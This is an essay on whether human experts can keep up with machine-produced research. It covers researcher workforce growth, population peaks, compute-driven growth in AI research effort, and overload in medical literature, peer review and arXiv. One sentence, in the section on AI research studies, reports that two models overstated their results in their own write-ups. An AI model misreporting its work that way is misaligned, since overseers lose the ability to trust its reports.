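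The balance depends on *a* staying roughly constant, and there are signs that it may not. Bloom and his colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. He argued that they have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. Longer training leaves fewer working years in a career, and a result that builds on more background may take longer to absorb.

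A human author had to work out a result before publishing it, so a new paper normally came with at least one person who could explain it. If a machine produces and checks the result, the paper no longer comes with such a person, and *p* can rise without any increase in *N*.

Faster growth in the number of researchers would do little to offset this. In the first section's imaginary field, output doubled every year, the number of experts grew by 3 percent a year, and the flow share after ten years was 0.16 percent. That share would be 0.19 percent with the UN's newer growth rate of 4.4 percent, and 0.24 percent if every country expanded its research workforce as fast as China did, by about 7 percent a year.

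## How many experts there could be

If the number of researchers kept growing by 4.4 percent a year, everyone on Earth would be a researcher by about 2180. The number of experts therefore has a limit, but it could be too far off to matter. This limit depends on population and the share of people who could do research. How fast the world could approach it depends mostly on how long training takes.

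### From school to independent research

A future researcher typically starts school at six, finishes at 18, completes a first degree at about 22 and earns a doctorate in her late twenties. In many sciences, she then spends several years as a postdoctoral researcher before running her own projects. If a government wants more experts and has to start with new university students, it will wait about ten years for the first of them.

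Even then the profession grows gradually, because each year's newcomers are few compared with the people already in it. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts who each work for 40 years, and it grows by 3 percent a year. That takes 42 newcomers in the first year and slightly more each year after. Now suppose the government permanently doubles the number of students who start the ten-year training.

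| Years after the decision | Experts without the expansion | Experts with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,305 | 1,305 | 0% |
| 10 | 1,344 | 1,400 | 4% |
| 20 | 1,806 | 2,529 | 40% |
| 30 | 2,427 | 4,046 | 67% |
| 49 | 4,256 | 8,512 | 100% |

If the intake doubles, the number of experts takes 49 years to reach twice what it would otherwise have been, because the last person from the smaller classes must retire first. After that it grows by 3 percent a year again, so doubling the intake does not permanently raise the growth rate. Official counts of researchers would rise sooner because they include doctoral students, most of whom are not yet experts.

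Many people also drop out. The PIE News' *Global HE enrolment reaches 269 million as student mobility triples* (2026) summarizes a UNESCO report that found enrollment in universities and colleges has more than doubled in two decades and now equals 43 percent of the usual age group. Graduation has risen more slowly. The number of graduates equaled 22 percent of the number of people of graduating age in 2013 and 27 percent in 2024. UNESCO concludes that completion has lagged behind enrollment, though the gap between 43 and 27 percent is not a dropout rate, because the two ratios cover different groups.

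More women than men leave the path to a research career at its later stages. Worldwide, 114 women enroll in higher education for every 100 men, yet women are underrepresented among doctoral students. They made up 31.5 percent of researchers in 2021, according to Istanbul Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*. Part of this gap probably reflects lower enrollment of women in the past. In Central and Southern Asia, only 68 women were enrolled per 100 men in 2000, and people who were students then are now in mid-career.

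### The peak in population

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Population growth alone would raise the number of experts by only about a quarter. The UN Population Division's website listed no newer edition of the projections in late November 2026.

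UN demographers estimate an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak this century, and they have been lowering their population projections. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) compares successive editions. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. In 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 it expected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The 2024 projection assumes that birth rates will recover slightly in many countries where women have fewer than two children on average. If they don't, the peak will probably be lower.

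The working-age population stops growing sooner than the total population. In *The Global Labor Market and the End of World Population Growth*, Leibbrandt and Lam use the UN's figures to project that the number of people aged 15 to 64 will grow by about 0.4 percent a year until 2070, when it will peak at 6.3 billion, a billion more than in 2025. Later retirement would not change the date much. The New Daily (2024) defines working age as 18 to 69 and puts the peak in 2075.

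Almost all of the additional billion people will live in Africa, which by 2040 will be the only region with a growing working-age population. Sub-Saharan Africa has 96 researchers per million inhabitants, compared with a world average of 1,486. At the sub-Saharan rate, another billion people would include about 100,000 researchers. Whether population growth produces many experts thus depends largely on African schools and universities.

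### Ideas in a shrinking population

After the peak, population growth turns negative. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what this would do to the production of ideas if people were their only source. In the simplest version of his model, everybody who works also has new ideas, and

growth rate of knowledge = *α* × *N*,

where *N* is the population and *α* is a constant. With a constant population, knowledge grows by the same percentage forever. If the population instead shrinks at a rate *η*, the growth rate of knowledge shrinks along with it, and the stock of knowledge approaches a limit:

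final knowledge = initial knowledge × *e*^(*g* ÷ *η*),

where *g* is the growth rate at the start. If knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year and the population falls by 1 percent a year, knowledge ends up at *e*, or about 2.7, times its initial level.

The limit is lower if ideas get harder to find. Jones models this by dividing the growth rate by a power of the existing stock of knowledge, so each further percentage increase takes more work as knowledge accumulates. Using estimates from Bloom and colleagues, he finds that living standards would level off only 60 to 90 percent above today's. In this outcome, which he calls the *Empty Planet*, knowledge and incomes stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

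The other outcome is the *Expanding Cosmos*, in which the population and living standards both keep rising. Jones models parents who choose how many children to have, then asks which policy would be best for society, given that each additional person also contributes ideas that benefit everyone. That policy leads to the Expanding Cosmos if society adopts it early enough. If the population shrinks for too long first, even the best policy can end in an Empty Planet.

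The 1 percent decline is an illustration, and it is steeper than anything the UN projects this century. The UN projects a fall from 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s to 10.2 billion in 2100, which is less than a tenth of a percent a year. Jones's model also has no separate research profession, whereas a real society can offset a falling population for a long time by moving a larger share of its people into research. A population that levels off also has a different effect from one that shrinks. In the version of the model where ideas get harder to find, a constant population keeps producing new ideas, but the stock of ideas grows by a smaller percentage each year.

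Machines that produce ideas would remove Jones's limit on knowledge, but not the limit on understanding, which by definition requires people. A shrinking population may even be worse for understanding than for knowledge in his model, where the stock of knowledge never falls. If each of 1,000 experts can keep 200 results fresh in mind, and each result needs two experts, together they can maintain 100,000 results. If the profession shrinks to 500 experts, it can maintain 50,000, unless someone finds a shorter way to explain the results.

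Such losses may have precedents. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought these cases might show knowledge decaying, but he considered such decay of limited importance for the world as a whole.

### Talent that research now misses

Population is a poor guide to the number of experts in the near term, because few of the people who could become experts do. At least three changes could raise the number without population growth.

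Universities could reach more people. Around 80 percent of young people in Western Europe and North America are in higher education, compared with only 9 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 30 percent in South and West Asia. If the whole world reached 80 percent, the global enrollment rate would almost double. Studying abroad already helps some students whose own countries have few university places. The number of students abroad rose from 2.1 million in 2000 to nearly 7.3 million in 2023, but they are still only 3 percent of all students.

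More women could become researchers. If there were as many women as men in research, and the number of men stayed the same, the world would have 37 percent more researchers.

Careers could also last longer. The United Nations expects life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. Extending the average career from 40 years to 50 would eventually raise the number of experts by a quarter, if the same number entered each year. This would take effect faster than training new people, because it retains experts who are already trained.

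Each of these changes can multiply the number of researchers only once. Spread over several decades, they could keep that number growing by a few percent a year, as it does now.

### Working out a ceiling

One way to estimate the maximum number of experts is to assume that the whole world had as many researchers per person as the leading country does today. According to The Asia Business Daily, South Korea had the highest rate in the world in 2023, with 490,256 full-time-equivalent researchers, or 9.5 per 1,000 inhabitants.

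1. Divide South Korea's 9.5 researchers per 1,000 people by the world's 1.486. The result is 6.4.
2. Divide the peak population of 10.3 billion by the 8.1 billion people alive in 2023. The result is 1.27.
3. Multiply the two. The world would have 8.1 times as many researchers as in 2023, or 98 million instead of 12 million.

The result depends on what one assumes about the people involved.

| Assumption | Researchers | Compared with 2023 |
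|---|---|---|
| South Korea's rate per working-age person, working-age peak | 85 million | 7 times |
| South Korea's rate per inhabitant, population peak | 98 million | 8 times |
| The same, with as many women as men in research | 148 million | 12 times |
| One in ten people of working age | 630 million | 52 times |

The estimate of 85 million accounts for aging. About 70 percent of South Koreans were of working age in 2023, a larger share than the world will have when its population peaks. The estimate of 148 million also corrects for the shortage of women among South Korean researchers. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Ranks Second Globally in R&D Expenditure-to-GDP Ratio* reports that women made up 24.2 percent of the country's researchers in 2024. The last row is deliberately extreme. It would require more than six times as many researchers per inhabitant as South Korea has, and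 it is doubtful that so many people could or would do the work.

South Korea's rate is a benchmark, not a biological limit, but it may overstate how many people could explain new scientific results. About 65 percent of the country's research spending in 2023 went to developing products and processes, and only 15 percent went to basic research. Many of the 98 million would therefore be engineers developing new products such as phones and batteries.

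The number of researchers worldwide would reach 98 million in the mid-2080s if it grew by 3.4 percent a year from 2023, which is within the range of recent growth rates. At 4.4 percent, it would reach that number in the early 2070s. The ceiling is therefore unlikely to limit growth for several decades, and until then the slow pace of training is the tighter limit. Reaching 98 million would be an eightfold increase, which output that doubled every year would achieve in three years.

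By the same calculation, a society could put off Jones's Empty Planet by having a larger share of its people do research. If the population fell by 1 percent a year while the number of researchers per person rose from the world average to South Korea's level, the total number of researchers would not fall below its starting level for about 185 years.

### What it would take

A workforce of 98 million researchers would be nearly as large as today's teaching profession. The Chinese journalist 穆 (2026) reports in *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师* that UNESCO counts 107 million teachers worldwide. If each researcher worked for 40 years, almost 2.5 million would have to enter every year just to replace those who retired. Assuming the same career length, today's workforce of 12 million, growing by 4.4 percent a year, takes in about 600,000 a year.

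Universities have 269 million students, so they could in principle supply 2.5 million researchers a year, which is less than 1 percent of enrollment. Preparing enough students at school may be harder. The world needs 50 million additional teachers by 2030, including 44 million for universal primary and secondary education, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). More than half of the new recruits would only replace teachers who leave. In about two-fifths of the 68 countries UNESCO examined, teachers earn less than professionals with similar qualifications.

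Schools and laboratories would also compete for some of the same people. The additional 86 million researchers would be only 1.4 percent of the working-age population at its peak, but most would come from its best-educated members, who also become doctors, teachers and engineers. South Korea already has 17.3 full-time-equivalent researchers per 1,000 employed people.

The cost depends on researchers' pay and equipment costs relative to national income. South Korea spent 5.13 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development in 2024, while the UN Statistics Division puts the world average at 1.92 percent in 2023. If every country could hire researchers as cheaply, relative to its income, as South Korea does, the world would need to spend about 5 percent of GDP. If additional researchers cost as much relative to average world income as today's do, it would need to spend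 about 12 percent. Today's average cost per researcher is high relative to world income because most researchers work in richer countries.

It is also unclear who would pay people to understand results that machines had already found and checked. Companies carry out 81 percent of South Korea's research and development by value, presumably because they expect to profit from it. A company that can use a machine's result without understanding it has less reason to hire someone to explain it. Governments and universities would probably have to pay for much of that work, and public money covers only about a fifth of South Korea's research spending.

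## How machine research output grows with computing power

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion of them, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the file at 500 gigabytes. A connection that carries one gigabyte a second can copy it in about eight minutes, and the copy has all the skills of the original. Nobody can copy an expert's brain, so a second expert needs as many years of training as the first.

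A copied model does nothing until it has chips to run on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can efficiently handle about 870 requests to Kimi K2.6 at once, if each request is several thousand words long. Beyond that number, extra requests slow down the others without raising the total amount of work. A developer pays for training once but needs inference compute every time the model works, and so

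tasks a year = inference compute ÷ compute needed per task.

Output can grow because companies install more chips or because each task takes less computing. A company with 1,000 units of compute can do 100 tasks if each task takes ten units. With 2,500 units and one unit per task, it can do 2,500 tasks, 25 times as many.

### Where the estimate of 25 comes from

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses this reasoning to estimate how fast the research effort of the world's AI systems could grow. It measures that effort by the number of human researchers needed to make an equal contribution.

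1. In late 2022, a million tokens from OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 cost $20. By early 2025, a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. That is a 500-fold drop in less than three years, or about 10-fold a year.
2. The physical compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year.
3. Multiplying the two gives 25. The same budget buys ten times as much work from each chip, and there are 2.5 times as many chips.
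4. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the first step with figures on training. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, so "effective" training compute grows more than 10-fold a year. Very roughly, each doubling of effective training compute halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. These inputs are uncertain, and for growth in training compute alone, they cite a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year between 2022 and 2024.

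The claim that AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort comes from comparing annual growth rates of 2,400 percent and 4 percent, which differ by a factor of 600. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. At 25-fold growth a year, AI effort doubles every 11 weeks, while the number of human researchers takes almost 18 years to double, about 80 times as long.

The estimate gives the growth rate of AI research but not its current amount. If that amount is small, even fast growth adds little at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, compared with about ten million human researchers. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold a year, it would match the number of human researchers in 17 months.

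Growth could also be faster or slower than 25-fold a year. Developers might use the gains to run smarter models instead of more copies, which could be worth more. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, might raise growth to 75-fold a year. In a slower case that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, training runs stop growing, efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year and inference compute only doubles each year. AI effort would then grow fivefold a year, still doubling about every five months.

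### Crediting people with better tools

The comparison's figure for AI includes every improvement in chips and software, but its figure for people is only a headcount. Human researchers also get faster computers, and many use AI. A chemist who does three times as much work with an AI assistant still counts as one researcher. Critics of the estimate have argued that anyone who adjusts for the abilities of AI researchers should do the same for human ones.

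Better tools make human researchers more productive, but this closes little of the gap. To keep pace with 25-fold annual growth in AI effort, each researcher would have to become 24 times as productive every year. Even if tools doubled everyone's productivity every year, which would be extraordinary, human effort would grow 2.08-fold a year and the ratio of AI to human effort would still grow 12-fold.

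An estimate of the share of results that people understand should adjust for how fast people learn rather than how productive they are. A tool that helps people produce more results also gives them more to understand. Their capacity to understand grows only if tools also help them learn faster.

### More chips and cheaper answers

Epoch AI's measurements since then suggest that both sources of growth have been at least as strong as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. The world's capacity to run a model of a given size is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing power of all AI chips has grown at nearly the same rate, 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

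Growth can be faster for *agents*, models that work through long tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running code. Agents depend heavily on memory as well as computing speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold.

However, growth in hardware may slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total computing power will soon grow at about the same rate, because recently sold chips will make up most of it.

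Prices have fallen even faster than capacity has grown. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same for 0.04 cents a question.

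Multiplying 13 by 3.4 to get a 44-fold yearly growth in AI effort would count cheaper chips twice. A chip that costs less per calculation lowers the price of an answer and also lets companies install more compute for the same money. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a smaller price drop of five- to tenfold a year and traced it to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms.

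Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rises by 49 percent a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 gives 8.7, and multiplying that by 3.4 gives about 30-fold growth a year. The low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range gives about 11-fold. Dividing MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25 by 1.49 lowers it to about 17. These figures may still be too high, because some of the price drop could come from companies accepting lower profit margins, which does not let them run more copies.

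Benchmarks may also exaggerate the drop in price. Developers often train cheap models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI cautions that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Even when last year's abilities get cheaper, unsolved research problems may not get cheaper at the same rate, because they may require the newest and most expensive model.

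### Turning agents into workers

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many of these chips companies can make, so Li and Bye start with projected shipments of that memory, convert them into a number of chips, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all use frontier models, the most capable ones available.

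An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. The agents would therefore match about 140 to 720 million full-time workers in hours. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, could run as 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. The world has about 12 million researchers. If only 1 percent of the frontier agents did research, they would work between 12 and 60 percent as many hours as those researchers.

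As Li and Bye point out, this conversion counts only hours, so it ignores the quality of the work. The hours may also understate what agents do, because agents can work much faster than people. Agents can run nonstop only if they have enough tasks they can do without help. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, describes a study Anthropic did of its own staff, which found that agents spent 80 percent of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer.

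Other ways of converting AI work into an equivalent number of human workers give very different totals. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 and compared three ways of converting that output.

| Basis for comparison | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Tokens in eight hours of human thought (about 240,000) | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people eight hours (800,000 to 8 million) | 2.4 to 24 million |
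| OpenAI's computing power divided by that of a human brain | 100,000 |

The highest figure is 800 times the lowest. Epoch AI combined the first two methods to estimate 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It added that these workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the conversion applies only to tasks AI can already perform. The conversion factor also depends on the task and the model, so even the growth rate is uncertain.

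An equivalent number of hours does not make an agent equivalent to an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65 percent on average. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models tested in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

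### From attempts to results

More computing power lets a company make more attempts, but an attempt becomes knowledge only if it succeeds and a person or computer checks it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) says that about 45 percent of the papers have computer-checkable proof code.

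| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Manuscripts with computer-checkable proof code | about 325 |

Counting every attempt as a result would overstate the output about elevenfold, and counting every manuscript would overstate it about twofold. Even the count of 372 includes problems on which the model made progress without solving them. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). That is a low rate, but one day is too short to find every mistake in the papers that lack proof code.

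A success rate of 9 percent on research problems, mostly from single prompts, is remarkable. It also makes the link between compute and knowledge unusually direct, because with more compute OpenAI could try more problems or try the same ones repeatedly. Results would probably grow more slowly than attempts, since the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems are likely to be harder on average than the solved ones.

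Studies of AI research, in which models try to improve other models, give mixed evidence. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments worth running. On eight open-ended tasks, the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment so that a model could not win by being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

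That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, it would be 16 times as high after a year. If the trend continued, laboratories could run many more useful experiments on the same chips. But eight tasks and less than a year of data are a weak basis for projecting the trend far ahead.

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a harder test by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concludes that AI can "not yet"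 automate AI research.

The two studies are compatible because a model can be good at choosing the next experiment for a question someone else has posed and still fail to come up with a new method. The first two models in Epoch's test also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a count based on those write-ups would have shown more progress than the models made.

### What diminishing returns can do

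MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why extra research effort tends to yield less and less. Researchers find the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more work, as falling research productivity suggests. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years.

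Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work even more than people do, because they have the same training. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers may be slowed by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

A simple formula shows how strong these effects would have to be. Suppose output is proportional to effort raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the effort, and if *b* is 0.1, about a thousand times. The table gives the factor by which output grows each year.

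| Growth in effort per year | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 25 | 5.0 | 1.38 |
| 12-fold | 12 | 3.5 | 1.28 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 2.2 | 1.17 |
| 2-fold | 2 | 1.4 | 1.07 |

The number of human researchers grows by a factor of 1.03 to 1.044 a year, less than every entry in the table. If research effort grew fivefold a year, output growth would slow to 4.4 percent a year only if *b* were about 0.027. Doubling output would then take more than a hundred billion times the effort. Diminishing returns could thus turn rapid growth in effort into modest growth in output, but they alone are unlikely to make machine output grow as slowly as the number of human experts.

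### Laboratories and electricity bills

Physical experiments could slow the growth of machine research output in some fields. If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of growing cells, a model that does the thinking instantly only halves the total time. Running more projects side by side would help, but each needs equipment, materials and a person or machine to run the experiments. If every result in a field requires laboratory work and laboratory capacity grows by 4 percent a year, the field's output cannot grow much faster than that for long unless each experiment yields more.

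MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will hold back progress, so they estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in effort, rather than about 1,000-fold. They still expect rapid progress. Mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation could advance even if medicine and particle physics stood still. AI could also design better experiments and reanalyze old data, and robots might eventually do the laboratory work.

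This reply is stronger for progress as a whole than for any particular field. It implies that machine results will accumulate faster in some fields than in others. The share that experts understand could fall quickly in mathematics but hold steady in a branch of biology where each result still takes a year in the laboratory.

Compute is also scarce. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for supply. Unless models become efficient enough to make up the difference, the price of access to the best ones will rise. Research also has to compete for compute with other uses of AI, such as writing software and answering questions.

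A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. If the combined computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year while a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power each year, spending has to grow by 68 percent a year. After ten years, it would reach about $180 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces today. Hardware growth therefore has to slow within a decade or so, unless chips get cheaper much faster or AI makes the economy far larger.

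Growth would then depend mainly on efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse think efficiency could still improve a lot, since by some measures language models use about 100,000 times as much computation in training as a human brain uses by adulthood. They give roughly even odds that having AI do AI research would make progress self-accelerating.

### Answers that a computer can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on its abilities.

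One practical reason for such a gap is that programs can check some kinds of work more reliably than others. A model can write a thousand attempts at a formal proof, and a checking program will pick out any that are correct. Developers can use the same check to reward a model for correct answers during training. Neither method works well for choosing a research question or interpreting an ambiguous experiment, because no program can reliably tell a good choice from a bad one. OpenAI's mathematics papers and Epoch's tests of everyday work fit this pattern. TasteVal fits it less well, because Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on open-ended tasks.

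The gap affects the understood share because that share includes only verified results. In mathematics, computers can check results, so the number of verified results can grow with computing power. In fields where people have to verify results, machines can produce claims faster than people can check them.

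## Reading and reviewing capacity that is already exceeded

Medical researchers were publishing results faster than doctors could read them long before machines wrote any. In 1979 the British doctor Archie Cochrane criticized his profession for not keeping critical summaries of all relevant randomized trials, which are experiments that assign patients to treatments at random. At the time, about 14 reports of such trials came out each day. In *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*, Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers (2010) estimate that by the end of 2007 the daily output was about 75 trial reports and 11 systematic reviews, which search out and assess all the trials on one question.

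### Medical trials and the doctors who read them

Bastian and her colleagues counted trial reports from 1950 to 2007 in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers, and in a register that thousands of volunteers had compiled, partly by searching old journals by hand. Neither count is exact, because both databases often list one trial more than once, journals fail to label some trials as trials, and researchers never publish many others. But both show a steep rise. An increase from 14 to 75 a day in 28 years is growth of about 6 percent a year, a little faster than the scientific literature as a whole.

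Those figures are out of date. Rada, in *How much health evidence is there in the world*, put the number of systematic reviews in 2014 at over 30 a day, at least three times the earlier estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) counted nearly 80 a day in 2019, so reviews were by then appearing as fast as trials had in 2007. Heneghan, in *How many Cochrane reviews are needed?*, found 454,000 trials in the PubMed database by 2012 and forecast about 50,000 new ones a year by 2021, or 137 a day.

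The best-known estimate of the reading time comes from Alper and colleagues (2004), in *How much effort is needed to keep up with the literature relevant for primary care?* They listed 341 journals that a primary-care doctor might need and counted about 7,300 articles a month. Five doctors timed themselves evaluating a random sample of 50 articles. At that pace, one doctor would need 627.5 hours to evaluate a month's articles, or about 29 hours every weekday. *Drug information resources used by nurse practitioners and collaborating physicians* and many other papers repeat this figure.

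Doctors read far less than that. Surveys collected in *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us* mostly found three to four hours a week, and *Evaluation of the informatician perspective* cites a survey in which pediatricians averaged about one hour. Four hours a week is about one thirty-sixth of the reading time in Alper's estimate.

The estimated 627.5 hours allow about five minutes per article, including letters and editorials. That is enough time to decide whether an article matters but not to understand it. The total equals the work of 3.6 full-time doctors, so a team of four could screen everything for every primary-care doctor in the world.

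Systematic reviews are meant to divide the work in this way. Reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network, included an average of about 12 trials each. If that was typical, the 11 reviews published each day could cover about 130 trials, well above the 75 trials published each day. But Bastian and her colleagues found that only a minority of all trials had ever been included in a systematic review. Many reviews overlapped heavily, and some of their capacity had to go to older trials. Reviews also took more and more work. Some were longer than the combined reports of their trials, and the Cochrane Collaboration could not keep even half of its reviews up to date.

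### A hundred million hours of peer review

Journals usually ask a few experts in a paper's field to judge it before publication. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that this peer review took over 100 million hours worldwide in 2020, by estimating the number of reviews and assuming six hours for each.

A hundred million hours of peer review would keep about 55,000 people busy full time for a year. The world had roughly 10.5 million researchers in 2020, so peer review took up about half a percent of their working time. Researchers have plenty of time in total, but too few of them know the subject of a given paper and will review it, usually for no pay. If the hours needed doubled every year, peer review would take all the working time of the 2020 workforce in under eight years.

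AI conferences have already had to expand their reviewing quickly. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2020, and its organizers recruited about 20,500 reviewers. At four reviews per paper, each reviewer would have to write about four. Large conferences find reviewers among the people who submit papers, so the number of reviewers can grow with the number of authors. This stops working if each author submits many more papers.

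The available evidence does not show that such rapid recruitment has made decisions worse. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept a paper in 26 percent of cases in 2014 and 23 percent in 2021, although the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that rerunning the 2021 review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Peer review was therefore already unreliable when the conference was small. Submissions have more than doubled since 2021, so the comparison may no longer hold.

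Machine-written papers can take much less skilled work to write than to review. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes one system that writes a complete paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If three experts each spend six hours reviewing a $15 paper, they spend 18 hours judging something that took almost no skilled work to write. The survey also concludes that fully automated systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences, so most of that reviewing time would go into rejecting papers.

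### arXiv's cap on submissions

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science often post their papers on arXiv, a public server, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check whether each submission belongs there. The growth rates below are calculated from arXiv's own counts, given in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

| Month | Submissions | Growth per year since the previous row |
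|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies split into several articles.

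arXiv had tried other measures first. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Much of what it had been receiving was low-effort AI writing, but good review articles save other people reading time, so the rule also made some of the most useful papers slower to appear. In 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established author to endorse them. It also threatened a year's suspension for anyone who submits unchecked AI output, though CERN Courier (2026) reports that this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist.

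On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, which Boboris called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. Growth of 40 percent a year would have raised it by nearly 3 percent. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month of data isn't enough to tell.

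The limit may have only a small effect, because most researchers never write more than two papers a month. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

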